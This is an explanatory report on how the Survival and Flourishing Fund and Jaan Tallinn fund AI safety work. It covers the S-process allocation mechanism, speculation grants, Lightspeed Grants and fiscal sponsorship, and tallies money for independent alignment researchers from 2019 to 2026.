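# The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn's funding of independent AI safety researchers

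## Tallinn's giving and how the S-process divides it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019, runs application rounds and publishes recommendations on where donors should give money to reduce risks to humanity's survival. Its main donor, and in recent rounds its only one, is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Most of the money goes to work on AI safety, with smaller sums for biosecurity and other causes. SFF divides the money using its own procedure, the S-process (short for "simulation process"). A panel of evaluators, called Recommenders, estimate in numbers how much good each additional dollar would do, and software calculates grant sizes from those estimates. Successful applicants are mostly institutes, university groups and campaigning organisations, but a few are independent researchers.

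Independent alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, and hold no post at a laboratory, university or research institute. They rely on grants from donors for their living costs because no employer pays them and their work, often theory that anyone can read free online, has no buyer. Donors who give through charitable accounts usually need a charity to receive the money. A registered charity can act as a fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering a grant for a person or project without charity status. For instance, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity behind the web forum LessWrong, as the recipient of money for research led by John Wentworth.

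### Tallinn's money and his pledge

Tallinn came to AI risk around 2009 through the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine much smarter than its makers would not share their goals by default. Nathan Labenz, the technology writer and entrepreneur who interviewed him on stage for the *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, first met him eight years earlier, when Tallinn had recently finished with Skype and was speaking at a Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Tallinn later helped found and fund the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the two organisations highlighted in Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). In *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020), the *Fortune* editor Jeremy Kahn wrote that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat than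 any other technology investor.

Tallinn's wealth comes from Skype, cryptocurrency and later investments, including an early stake in the AI company Anthropic. Before SFF existed, much of his giving went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups. SFF took over a large part of that grantmaking in 2019.

The following year, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn announced "for common knowledge" that each year from 2020 to 2024 he would give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. In 2021 the low was $718.11, so he owed $14.4 million, and he gave $22 million. In 2024 the low was $2,100, so he owed $42 million. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reported giving $51 million, plus $2 million for administration and philanthropic software. The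 amount he owed had nearly tripled in three years because the price of ether had risen, regardless of how much money the field could use.

Both totals count what Tallinn calls endpoint grants, which reach a final recipient. They exclude overhead and should also exclude money for intermediaries that choose recipients themselves. The distinction is unclear in practice. His 2021 figure included $1.9 million for organisations that regrant, and he said some of it probably did not belong there, though he had exceeded his target by enough for this not to matter.

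Tallinn's pledge ended with 2024, but he has kept giving. By April 2025 he had made over $4 million in endpoint grants for the year and promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round, which eventually recommended $34.33 million. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for spending the rest of his money before advanced AI arrives, Tallinn replied that he had none. He wrote that his forecasts were too uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was not obvious what to buy with it. He also explained why, as an Estonian, he gives so much in the United States. When he took up AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived around San Francisco, with a few more in Oxford, and he found his collaborators there.

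### Who recommends and who pays

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), in its answers to applicants, calls itself a website that organises materials for donations, and it does not make grants itself. Charities get their money from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor proposes gifts. Payment typically takes about 20 business days after approval, and the donor-advised fund's own checks can add one to three months. Companies get their money from Survival and Flourishing Corp, a separate public benefit corporation that has Tallinn as its primary client and takes no shares in return. The paying organisation sets any reporting requirements. SFF asks for no reports and generally does not follow what grantees do afterwards, so its published tables list intended donations without reporting results.

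Tallinn has no obligation to follow those tables either. Under SFF's rules, a Funder may make grants that the S-process did not endorse, and SFF cautions in each announcement that some recommendations may fall through because the paperwork is too slow or difficult. He also gives outside the rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) put the money expected from that year's single round at $19.86 million, well under half of the $51 million he gave in 2024. Payments trail recommendations by months, but timing alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. When discussing his 2021 giving, he said that the S-process could not by itself handle the sums he expected to owe.

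### From valuations to grant sizes

Tallinn begins each round by choosing the Recommenders. In 2021 he listed candidates, looked for a variety of views and a mix of new and returning Recommenders, and made the final selection partly at random. There were six Recommenders that year and twelve in each of the 2024 and 2025 rounds. Each Recommender looks through the applications and declares conflicts of interest, and the others vote on which decisions that person must sit out.

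Each Recommender then draws a marginal utility function for every application they want to consider. This curve shows how valuable the next dollar would be, given what the applicant already has, and it may never rise. In 2021 Recommenders entered three numbers into the software for each curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how far the line between those points should bend. The software uses the curves to find where each Recommender's next dollar would be most valuable. It does not compare values between Recommenders, so a Recommender who multiplied every value by ten would change nothing.

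The Recommenders then hold several meetings over several weeks. The software identifies where they disagree most, and they discuss those cases and revise their curves until a deadline, when the curves become final. Tallinn reads their notes and draws a curve for each Recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar. A Recommender whose reasoning impresses him gets a higher curve and so a larger budget. In the 2021 round, the most trusted Recommender directed roughly twice as much as the least trusted.

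The simulation combines the two layers to allocate the budget $1,000 at a time. At each step, it uses Tallinn's curves to choose the Recommender with the strongest claim to direct the money, then uses that Recommender's curves to choose the application where it would do the most good. It then moves every affected curve to its next point and repeats the process until the budget runs out. Because the whole round is stored as a table of functions, Tallinn can change how much he trusts one Recommender and immediately see the effect on every grant, which SFF calls simulating "counterfactual delegation scenarios". At the end, he can adjust the amounts by hand.

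Two additions have made the S-process more complicated. The Synthetic Mean Recommender, used in 2024 and 2025, is an artificial panel member whose curves are an average of everyone's, weighted to give each person equal influence. It accounted for about 9% of the money recommended in 2024 and 10% in 2025. The matching pledge, introduced in 2025, is a promise by the Funder to match outside donations up to a limit. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted a pledge by counting the outside money it might attract.

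The difference between delegating and averaging matters a great deal to a lone researcher, as an invented example shows. Recommenders A and B direct $100,000 each, and a researcher and an institute have applied. A values the first dollar given to the researcher at 1 and the first dollar given to the institute at 0.5. These values fall in a straight line, reaching 0 at $100,000 for the researcher and $500,000 for the institute. B values every dollar given to the researcher at 0 and the first dollar given to the institute at 1, with the institute's value falling in a straight line to 0 at $500,000.

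Suppose first that A and B ignore each other's spending. B gives everything to the institute. A funds the researcher until the next dollar would be worth as much at the institute, then splits the rest to keep those two values equal. If x is the researcher's grant from A in thousands of dollars, then 1 − x/100 = 0.5 − (100 − x)/1,000, so the grant is about $54,500.

In the real procedure, the Recommenders take turns, and the value of further funding on each curve depends on what everyone has already given. B's $100,000 therefore also lowers the value A places on giving the institute more. A's condition becomes 1 − x/100 = 0.5 − (200 − x)/1,000, and the researcher's share rises to about $63,600.

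If the two people's curves are averaged and the $200,000 is spent as one pot, the researcher's first dollar is worth 0.5 and the institute's is worth 0.75. The institute therefore gets almost $167,000 before the researcher gets anything.

| Rule (invented example) | Researcher | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation, each ignoring the other's spending | $54,500 | $145,500 |
| Delegation in turns, curves responding to all spending | $63,600 | $136,400 |
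| One pot, averaged curves | $7,700 | $192,300 |

This is why SFF notes under each table of results that the design generally favours what "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" and that the list does not represent the group's average opinion. B's indifference does not reduce the researcher's grant, and neither would outright opposition unless B changed A's mind, because the curves do not distinguish a useless grant from a harmful one. In 2025 the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000, although at least two of the twelve Recommenders publicly disowned it.

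Turn-taking also makes the published columns harder to interpret. A Recommender who likes an applicant may give it nothing because another Recommender has already funded it. A zero can therefore mean dislike, lack of interest, or confidence that a colleague would fund the applicant.

### Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the 2021 round

Zvi Mowshowitz gave the fullest inside description of the S-process in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, a long post from December 2021. Mowshowitz, a writer and former professional player of the card game Magic, had just served on a panel that allocated $9.6 million. He praised his colleagues' honesty and effort but was unhappy with much else.

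The first problem was a lack of time. The panel held four long meetings, and its members spent many more hours on reading and calls, but most applications that were investigated at all were investigated by one person for a few hours. Some six- and seven-figure grants were based on remarkably little investigation. Recommenders relied on impressions they already had, or on the fact that someone else had funded the group before. Mowshowitz did not think he could have doubled his hours, and proposed paying assistants to look into every applicant before the panel started.

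Mowshowitz advised applicants to apply and ask for a lot because of the shape of the curves. With the default straight line, an applicant who can use $1 million is still rated half as valuable at $500,000 as at the first dollar, while one who can use only $100,000 is rated at zero once it has that amount. In the invented example, if the researcher persuades A that money would remain useful up to $200,000, perhaps as a second year's salary, and nothing else changes, A's entire $100,000 goes to the researcher instead of $63,600. A Recommender can correct for this by bending the curve, and Mowshowitz says the panel tried, but not nearly enough. He later regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, and blamed the default curves and the institute's modest request.

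This is harder on individuals than on institutions. An institute can always describe another hire, but one person's salary has a natural limit, which a truthful applicant will state.

Social ties also affected who got funded. SFF has no formal link to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, but a majority of the 2021 money went to organisations with the movement's branding in their application titles. Mowshowitz, who is not a member, saw several causes. Insiders knew that the fund existed and what it looked for, Recommenders who were short of time could vouch for people they knew, and familiar labels put people at ease. Ties that were too close could hurt an applicant, because a Recommender with a conflict of interest cannot fund them. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone, which he would gladly have supported, but he thought recusal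 mattered less than one might expect because other panel members could step in.

In the 2025 round, for example, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, were among the six Recommenders of the Main Track, the largest of three groups with their own budgets. The round recommended $1,607,000 for the institute, with $46,000 from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the separate Freedom Track. Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn in 2018, was also on the Main Track. None of this is evidence of favouritism, and in a field this small, a panel that didn't know the applicants might know too little to judge them. But it does mean that a researcher nobody on the panel has heard of starts at a large disadvantage.

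Mowshowitz also worried that one enthusiast could too easily fund something the others thought harmful. The panel had begun with a rule that any member's objection would keep a grant off the public list but would not stop the grant. Members disliked the rule because anyone who did not object would seem to have endorsed everything, and they voted unanimously to drop it. Mowshowitz suggested letting people enter negative values. SFF's later announcements take the milder approach of listing the grant with one asterisk for a single public disendorsement and two asterisks for two or more.

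Two applicants replied to him under the post. ALLFED, a charity that plans for feeding people after a nuclear war, disputed his claim that it had miscalculated the yearly risk of such a war and failed to correct the error. After several hours on the phone with him, it revised the estimate, and he added a postscript saying he was satisfied. A co-founder of the AI Objectives Institute, whose grant was the only one he called actively harmful, denied that the group had the political agenda he saw in it, but conceded that its first public statements had stressed the wrong things. These exchanges suggest that he judged particular groups quickly, as he had said himself, but they don't bear on his description of the mechanism.

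Some of what Mowshowitz described has changed. Since 2024 the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, with three Recommenders each, have brought in people with other priorities, and Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track in both 2024 and 2025. For 2026, according to the grants directory Granted AI (2026), SFF added theme rounds of $2 million to $4 million each with their own expert Recommenders, which should help with technical work that generalists cannot assess quickly. The shortage of time probably has not eased, since the twelve Recommenders of 2025 had to consider more than eighty successful applications as well as all those they turned down.

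The larger change is in the supply of money. Mowshowitz thought the 2021 round had too much. No panel member would have spent the whole budget if given it, so an applicant needed only one member who preferred making the grant to keeping the cash. By 2025 Tallinn was calling SFF's funds "ridiculously contested", and he offered matching pledges partly to push applicants towards other donors. When money is short, an applicant has to rank above others on at least one member's list, and mild approval from several members may bring nothing. That should help a researcher whose work one member strongly favours, provided that member has time to read it.

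Mowshowitz doubted that the panel had enough time to evaluate small applicants. He wrote that funding individuals is great if done well, and far better than funding organisations. Others argued to him that SFF should give money to smaller funds to regrant, because those funds had time to look for people whom a panel like his could not evaluate. He disliked giving grants for regranting, but he counted John Wentworth among the clear successes of one regranter, the Long-Term Future Fund.

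## Routes by which the money reached individuals, 2019 to 2023

In late 2019, Oliver Habryka, who was helping SFF distribute its money, told applicants that it could fund charities but not individuals. Anyone without a charity had to join one, found one or persuade one to sponsor them. Habryka said the main reason was that sending money to individuals is much more complicated, legally and logistically. University researchers were better placed because a university counts as a charity, and Andrew Critch, the mathematician who set up SFF with Tallinn's support, saw no objection to their applying.

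### The sponsor rule and what it costs

In March 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund still told applicants that it could not recommend money for an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor, and that the researcher must have an agreement with the sponsor before applying.

One such sponsor is Ashgro, a US charity that hosts AI safety projects and has received SFF money on behalf of several of them. Under the terms in Ashgro's *FAQs* as of July 2025, a sponsored project legally becomes a project of Ashgro. Ashgro hires the researcher as an employee, does the accounting, legal and tax work, and typically keeps 5% to 10% of revenue, depending on the project's size and complexity. The researcher still pays income tax on the salary, and the project has to obey charities' limits on political activity. Founding a charity instead is expensive and slow, and Ashgro thinks it often isn't worth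 the trouble for a small or temporary project.

The timing may be a bigger obstacle than the fee. Ashgro's example of a strong candidate is an independent safety researcher who has already received a grant, but SFF wants the agreement in place before anyone has promised money. Some sponsors accept this. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation with Habryka, Austin Chen recalled that many people he knew had asked his funding platform, Manifund, to sponsor them in SFF's latest round. He also called SFF's application the most complicated he had ever seen.

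SFF has made exceptions to the rule by paying individuals who had not applied. In 2024 it set up an Initiative Committee, which chooses recipients without asking for proposals, so researchers cannot apply to it. SFF lists among the committee's grants that year an "unconditional gift" of $200,000 to Zvi Mowshowitz and $16,000 to the researcher Haydn Belfield, and names each person, not a charity, as the recipient.

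### A sister body for individuals

When SFF opened its first round of 2020, Habryka mentioned early plans for a separate round for individuals and small projects. A sister organization, Survival and Flourishing (SAF), later renamed Survival and Flourishing Projects, took on that work. According to *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, a notice on the effective altruism movement's website, SAF handled grants to individuals and generally not to US public charities, while SFF did the reverse. The two had overlapping leaders but no formal relationship. SAF also depended on fiscal sponsorship, as a project of the charity Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs. The *Survival and Flourishing* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, describes SAF's grants to individuals as smaller.

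It is unclear how much money went this way. SAF appears once in SFF's list of recommendations, as the source of $218,000 in late 2020 for an Oxford University programme that trained research scholars. The list covers only the S-process and the Initiative Committee, so it would omit any grants SAF made to individuals on its own. By 2026 SFF was telling researchers without a sponsor to find one, and did not refer them to its sister body.

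### Regranting through the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund, has a small team of managers who make grants to individuals as well as organisations. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) put expected spending for the year at $3 million to $8 million, up from $1.4 million in 2020, and mentioned an application to SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million to help fill the funding gap.

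The Long-Term Future Fund received less than it had asked for. In their report *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues listed $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, along with 18 grants worth $982,469. SFF's second round of 2021, on which Mowshowitz served, recommended $1,417,000 for the fund, more than for any other applicant. Another $762,000 followed in the second half of 2023, including $198,000 from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. These amounts total about $2.85 million.

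The fund's managers could examine a small application closely. One of the 18 grants gave Joe Collman $35,000 to continue independent research on amplification, a family of proposals in which people use AI assistants to supervise tasks too hard for them alone. Adam Gleave, the manager who assessed the application, had interviewed Collman and followed his work under two earlier grants. Gleave credited him with finding a new problem in a related proposal, in which AI systems debate in front of a human judge. But Gleave also worried that Collman had little finished work after several years of funding, and said he would give more weight to concrete output next time.

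Even this fund had trouble supporting open-ended work. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, calls a $50,000 grant for six months of general research by John Wentworth one of the most exciting in the batch. The managers passed it to a private donor because they believed at the time that such a loosely defined project might include work that a charity could not pay for. Charity law can therefore restrict what a researcher works on as well as who receives the money. The managers intended to make similar grants themselves in future.

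The fund pooled Tallinn's money with other donations, so nobody can say which researchers it paid for. Some of the researchers are also anonymous. The December report includes $90,000 for an unnamed person with "a strong track record in AI alignment" to work alone for six months, and it omits two other grants at the recipients' request.

### Speculation grants

In 2022, SFF began a faster route in which some 20 volunteers, now called Speculators, each received a budget from which they could approve grants without waiting for a round. Their combined budget was about $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. Critch and Habryka designed the process and its software. By February 2025, there were about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, all of it from Tallinn, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*.

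A Speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request, whereas a full round takes six to eight months. But a charity or company must still receive the money. The early announcement lists 24 grants worth about $1.7 million, all received by charities. Many funded mathematics and science programmes for young people. The closest to a grant for an individual researcher was $100,000 for Roman Yampolskiy's group at the University of Louisville, where he held a post.

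The grant is an advance on whatever the next round recommends. If an applicant has already received $Y and the round recommends a total of $Z, the later payment is

max(0, Z − Y).

In late 2023, Lightcone had a speculation grant of $250,000 and a recommendation of $410,000, which left $160,000 to pay. The Topos Institute had already been awarded a $70,000 speculation grant when the panel recommended $4,000, so it kept the $70,000 and got nothing more. Across that round, speculation grants exceeded the later recommendations by about $1.7 million. An applicant can't lose money by accepting a speculation grant, but SFF warns that a poor evaluation afterwards can damage the reputations of both the applicant and the Speculator.

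### How a Speculator's budget changes

A Speculator's budget rises or falls according to what the next panel thinks of the grant. SFF explains the calculation with an imaginary Speculator, Alice, who has $200,000.

In this example, Alice approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, leaving her with $150,000. SFF records an "impact future" for the grant, a note that her budget will change once the panel has judged it. In the next round, the Recommenders draw their curves as usual, and the software calculates the value of the institute's first $50,000 in "first dollars", a scale on which the most valuable dollar Tallinn gives in the round counts as 1. If the result is 33,000, the average dollar Alice spent was worth 66% of the most valuable one.

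Tallinn separately decides how much in total to put back into the Speculators' budgets. The software divides that sum by the total value of all the speculation grants, measured in first dollars, to get a multiplier. If the multiplier is 3, Alice's budget grows by 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, from $150,000 to $249,000. She never receives this money herself, because her budget is a spreadsheet entry that shows how far SFF plans to follow her suggestions.

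With a multiplier of 3, Alice breaks even if her grant is worth about 16,700 first dollars. But the multiplier also depends on everyone else's grants. If every speculation grant were twice as valuable, the multiplier would halve and nobody would gain. The programme grows only when Tallinn puts back more than the Speculators spent.

The system therefore rewards Speculators for predicting what the next panel will value more highly than other Speculators' choices. It does not separately reward speed, although that is the programme's purpose. It can also discourage Speculators from funding unknown researchers, because a Speculator loses the whole amount if the panel never takes an interest. SFF allows Speculators to fund things the panel is unlikely to value, but those who do so regularly will have less to spend later.

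Speculators sometimes also serve as Recommenders. Mowshowitz was on the public list of Speculators in February 2025 and served as a Recommender that year. The software excludes a Recommender's own curves when it calculates the value of that person's speculation grants, so he could not raise his budget by rating his own grants highly. He might still have influenced colleagues during the panel's discussions.

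### The objection about harmful grants

When SFF advertised the programme on the EA Forum, one reader commented that it might encourage Speculators to fund projects that could do serious harm. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of looking far better than every other speculation grant when the panel meets, but could also do so much damage that funding it is a mistake overall. If the value of a grant cannot fall below zero, a Speculator who wants a larger budget may fund it anyway.

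A example with invented figures shows how large the temptation might be. Suppose 20 Speculators each grant $50,000, and Tallinn puts $1 million back into their budgets. If the panel values all the grants equally, each Speculator gets back $50,000. But suppose one of them backs the risky project, and it succeeds so well that each of its dollars is worth 20 times a dollar spent by the others. Its $50,000 counts as 50,000 first dollars, and the other 19 grants count as 2,500 each. The multiplier is then about 10.3, and that Speculator gets back about $513,000. If the project succeeds one time in ten and the panel values it at zero otherwise, however much damage it does, the average return is about $51,000, slightly more than the safe choice returns.

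The reader added that having many Speculators makes the problem worse. Even if almost all of them see the danger, the most optimistic one can approve the grant alone and will face little competition for the reward. This is known as the unilateralist's curse.

Nobody from SFF replied to the post, but the programme has some safeguards. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, who have reputations to protect and are expected to tell one another about their decisions. The panel also meets within months, usually before a project has had time to succeed or fail on a large scale, so a gamble has to look good to the Recommenders while it could still do harm. These safeguards depend on people's judgement, and the formula would still score a harmful grant as merely worthless. The negative values that Mowshowitz proposed for the S-process would address this more directly, if SFF also subtracted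 them from Speculators' budgets.

SFF's managers can also intervene. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 they blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organisations, after about 25 groups had heard that they would get money. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million in grants. He thought it defeated the programme's purpose, which was to spare applicants from relying on a slow annual round.

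### Speculation grants as an entry requirement

A speculation grant has also become the normal way into a round. Anyone who submits SFF's application form automatically requests one, and only applicants who receive one are guaranteed consideration by the panel. Recommenders can directly add applications that did not receive one, but rarely do.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund told applicants for 2026 that "over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds" had received a speculation grant. This percentage leaves out applications that were never evaluated, so it does not show what share of all applicants received a grant. For example, if 1,000 people applied, Speculators approved 96 of them, and Recommenders added four more, the panel would evaluate 100 applications. Of those, 96% would have speculation grants, although 90% of applicants would have been turned away before the panel saw their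 applications. The real approval rate could be much higher or lower than in this example.

One advantage of the requirement for independent researchers is that a single Speculator can get their application to the panel, and the public list of Speculators includes people who know theoretical alignment work well, such as Yudkowsky, Soares, Jessica Taylor and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. But a researcher whom no Speculator finds promising will probably never reach the panel.

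### Lightspeed Grants

In 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure ran Lightspeed Grants, funded mainly by Tallinn. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* invited applications from individuals, charities and projects with no charitable sponsor. About five evaluators judged the applications. Lightcone and the funders chose them together for their general reasoning ability and their networks. The organisers aimed to decide within 60 days.

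Individuals could apply directly because Lightcone had changed the process so that they could arrange the legally required charity after the funding decision rather than before it. When a successful applicant needed a fiscal sponsor, Hack Club Bank provided one.

Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, slightly more than the $9.16 million from SFF's own process in the same half-year. SFF waited for Lightspeed's decisions and used them as inputs to its own, to avoid giving too much to anyone who had applied to both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published the two sets of results together, with Lightspeed's grants split into two instalments. These were among the largest for technical safety research that it listed under a person's surname:

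| Entry | First instalment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbar Cognition Theory | $203,200 | $269,200 |
| Payor Alignment Research | $210,000 | $266,000 |
| Wang AI Safety Research | $233,500 | $244,500 |
| Carey AI Safety Research | $0 | $191,000 |
| Raffel Alignment Methods Review | $0 | $111,000 |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | $85,400 | $100,400 |
| Nabeshima Interpretability Study | $69,900 | $88,900 |
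| Thibodeau Alignment Research | $71,000 | $88,000 |

By a rough count, 20 entries of this kind total about $1.8 million, or just under a fifth of Lightspeed's money. The first four account for more than half of the $1.8 million. The smallest grant, $1,000, funded work on tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Lightspeed also supported individuals outside AI safety, including $60,000 for Elizabeth Van Nostrand's work on vegan nutrition.

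Lightspeed put up the money for these 20 grants, and the table shows that none of them had a recommendation from SFF's own process in that round. This is weak evidence that SFF's panel would have rejected them, since some recipients may not have applied to SFF and others may have seemed fully funded by the time the panel decided. The table does not name the charity that would receive each grant. A surname in it also does not prove that someone worked alone, since the money might have paid for assistants or gone to a person with a university post.

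Habryka was involved in most of these routes. He helped distribute SFF's early grants, sat on the Long-Term Future Fund's team, co-designed speculation grants and worked on Lightspeed. A researcher who failed to impress him and the people he trusted therefore had fewer separate chances than there were programmes. He told Chen that he was very happy with the Lightspeed round but was planning a new funding system whose first priority was to attract donors.

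## Independent researchers in the published rounds, 2019 to 2026

Including Lightspeed's grants, SFF's late 2023 round totaled $21.29 million, its largest until 2025. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists the total for each round through 2024 and SFF's advance estimate. The last row of this table comes from the 2025 results.

| Round | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $1M–$2M | $2.01M |
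| Early 2020 | $0.8M–$1.5M | $1.82M |
| Late 2020 | $2.5M–$3M | $3.63M |
| Early 2021 | $9M–$10M | $9.76M |
| Late 2021 | $8M–$12M | $9.61M |
| Early 2022 | $5M–$10M | $8.06M |
| Late 2022 | $8M | $10M |
| Early 2023 | $10M | $21M |
| Late 2023, with Lightspeed | $9M–$21M | $21.29M |
| 2024 | $5M–$15M | $19.86M |
| 2024, AI hardware | $1M–$4M | $4.1M |
| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34.92M |

The rounds add up to about $146 million. Every round since late 2022 has exceeded the top of its estimate, so applicants have good reason to treat SFF's estimates as low. The largest round was in 2025, but SFF gave the most in 2023, when two rounds came to $42.3 million.

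### Named people before 2025

SFF's tables list applicants without describing their jobs, so any count of independent researchers depends on who qualifies as independent. The narrow count used here includes only entries that consist of a person's name. A wider count adds projects led by a single researcher. Both exclude university groups because their leaders hold university posts. For example, they leave out Angelina Wang's lab at Cornell, which received a recommendation of $170,000 in 2025.

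Several people in the earlier results did not go through SFF's panel, including Lightspeed's grantees and the two people the Initiative Committee chose in 2024.

Regranting makes the count less certain. In 2024 SFF recommended $530,000, or 2.7% of the main round, to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which chooses the final recipients. Some of that money may have reached independent researchers, but SFF's table lists only the fund.

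### Wentworth, Lorell and Payor in 2025

Three entries in the 2025 table are people: John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a combined $690,000 for them, or 2.0% of the round's $34.33 million. The higher total of $34.92 million includes speculation grants that exceeded the panel's later recommendations. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown on the EA Forum, 86% of the round went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, so the three researchers' share of the AI money was about 2.3%.

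All three do mathematical work. Wentworth studies whether different minds that observe the same world will settle on the same concepts. If they do, it would be easier to find human concepts inside an AI system. He and Lorell have developed a theory of "natural latents", hidden quantities that explain everything two sets of observations have in common and that someone could work out from either set alone. The bias of a coin is roughly such a quantity for two batches of a thousand flips. Payor is known for Payor's lemma, a result in the logic of provability that helps show when programs that can reason about each other's code will cooperate.

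| | Wentworth | Lorell | Payor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $108,000 | $80,000 | $105,000 |
| Freedom Track | $120,000 | $110,000 | $34,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean | $30,000 | $40,000 | $63,000 |
| Total recommended | $258,000 | $230,000 | $202,000 |
| Earlier speculation grant | $200,000 | $130,000 | $210,000 |
| Still due | $58,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Sponsor | Lightcone Infrastructure | Lightcone Infrastructure | Good Forever Foundation |

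These are large sums for individuals. SFF recommended money for 88 applications in the round, and the median recommendation was about $240,000, so Lorell's was almost exactly in the middle. Wentworth's was $31,000 below that of MATS Research, which trains groups of new AI safety researchers. The panel may still have valued the training programme much more than Wentworth's work, since a programme with other large donors may need less from Tallinn. SFF gives no period for the grants and describes each one as supporting research "led by" the person, so the money could cover more than one year or pay for assistants.

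The Synthetic Mean Recommender, the artificial panel member that averages everyone's curves, supplied 19% of the researchers' money, compared with 10% of the round as a whole. It funded only 31 of the 88 applications, including all three of theirs. When only one evaluator wants a grant, averaging can reduce it to almost nothing, so these figures suggest that several panel members supported the three applications. However, one or two very enthusiastic members can also raise an average.

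The tracks are a weaker guide to the panel's priorities than their names suggest. SFF set up the Freedom Track to oppose concentrations of authority and protect liberties such as free speech, aims that have little to do with the mathematics of concepts. But its three Recommenders could fund any eligible application, and SFF reported that Recommenders crossed track boundaries "substantially" in 2025. The three Freedom Track Recommenders directed $13.99 million, although SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. They averaged about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for each Main Track member and $0.6 million for each Fairness Track member. Because the software sets budgets using Tallinn's trust in each Recommender, he probably valued the Freedom Track members' judgement unusually highly. For a theorist, these three people's views could matter more than how well the application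 fitted the track's theme.

Mowshowitz was one of the three, and he had praised the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 for backing Wentworth. The Freedom Track supplied the largest part of Wentworth's recommendation, but it is unclear how much of this came from Mowshowitz because SFF doesn't publish individual Recommenders' allocations. Recommenders may publish their own figures if they protect their colleagues' anonymity.

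The three researchers received most of their money before the panel's decision, through speculation grants, which are advances on the panel's recommendation. These grants covered 77% of their recommended total, compared with about 21% for the round as a whole. Payor's $210,000 speculation grant was among the largest to any successful applicant, only $5,000 less than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's. After the panel's decision, Wentworth and Lorell received another $158,000 between them. Payor received nothing more because his advance exceeded his recommendation by $8,000, but he could keep the difference.

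The early grants probably affected when the researchers were paid more than how much they received. If no Speculator had acted and the panel had still considered their applications, it might well have recommended similar amounts. But timing matters a lot to someone with no salary, and SFF pays most speculation grants within a month of approval.

### Projects built around one researcher

At least three other 2025 entries depend heavily on one person. Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leads the Eisenstat Research Program. Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch, a website that grades AI companies' safety practices. Vanessa Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which works on a mathematical theory of learning agents.

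| | Eisenstat Research Program | AI Lab Watch | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $251,000 | $276,000 | $47,000 |
| Freedom Track | $195,000 | $94,000 | $71,000 |
| Synthetic Mean | $147,000 | $0 | $22,000 |
| Total recommended | $593,000 | $371,000 | $140,000 |
| Earlier speculation grant | $20,000 | $170,000 | $50,000 |
| Still due | $573,000 | $201,000 | $90,000 |
| Sponsor | Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Ashgro, half each | Lightcone Infrastructure | Ashgro |

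The Fairness Track gave nothing to these projects either. Together, the projects and the three named people account for $1.79 million, or 5.2% of the round.

The wider figure is a less reliable measure of money for independent researchers. SFF lists the purpose of each grant only as general support and gives no budget or staff list, so some of the money may pay other people. The Eisenstat grant is more than twice as large as Wentworth's, which suggests several salaries or several years of work. CORAL's recommendation is smaller than any of the named researchers', but its leader calls it a laboratory and may share the money with colleagues. AI Lab Watch monitors companies and does not do alignment research in the usual sense.

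Other entries are harder to classify. One recommendation of $328,000 covers both the AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research, the business of the independent researcher Koen Holtman, without dividing the money between them. Medronho ($564,000) and Missing Measures ($338,000) may also be very small teams, but their entries don't name a leader. If all three recommendations were counted, the total would rise to about 8.8% of the round.

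The Eisenstat grant also shows that a researcher can win a large grant without a large speculation grant. An early speculation grant of $20,000 was enough to guarantee the application a place in the round, and the panel recommended almost 30 times that amount.

### Sponsors and panel members with several roles

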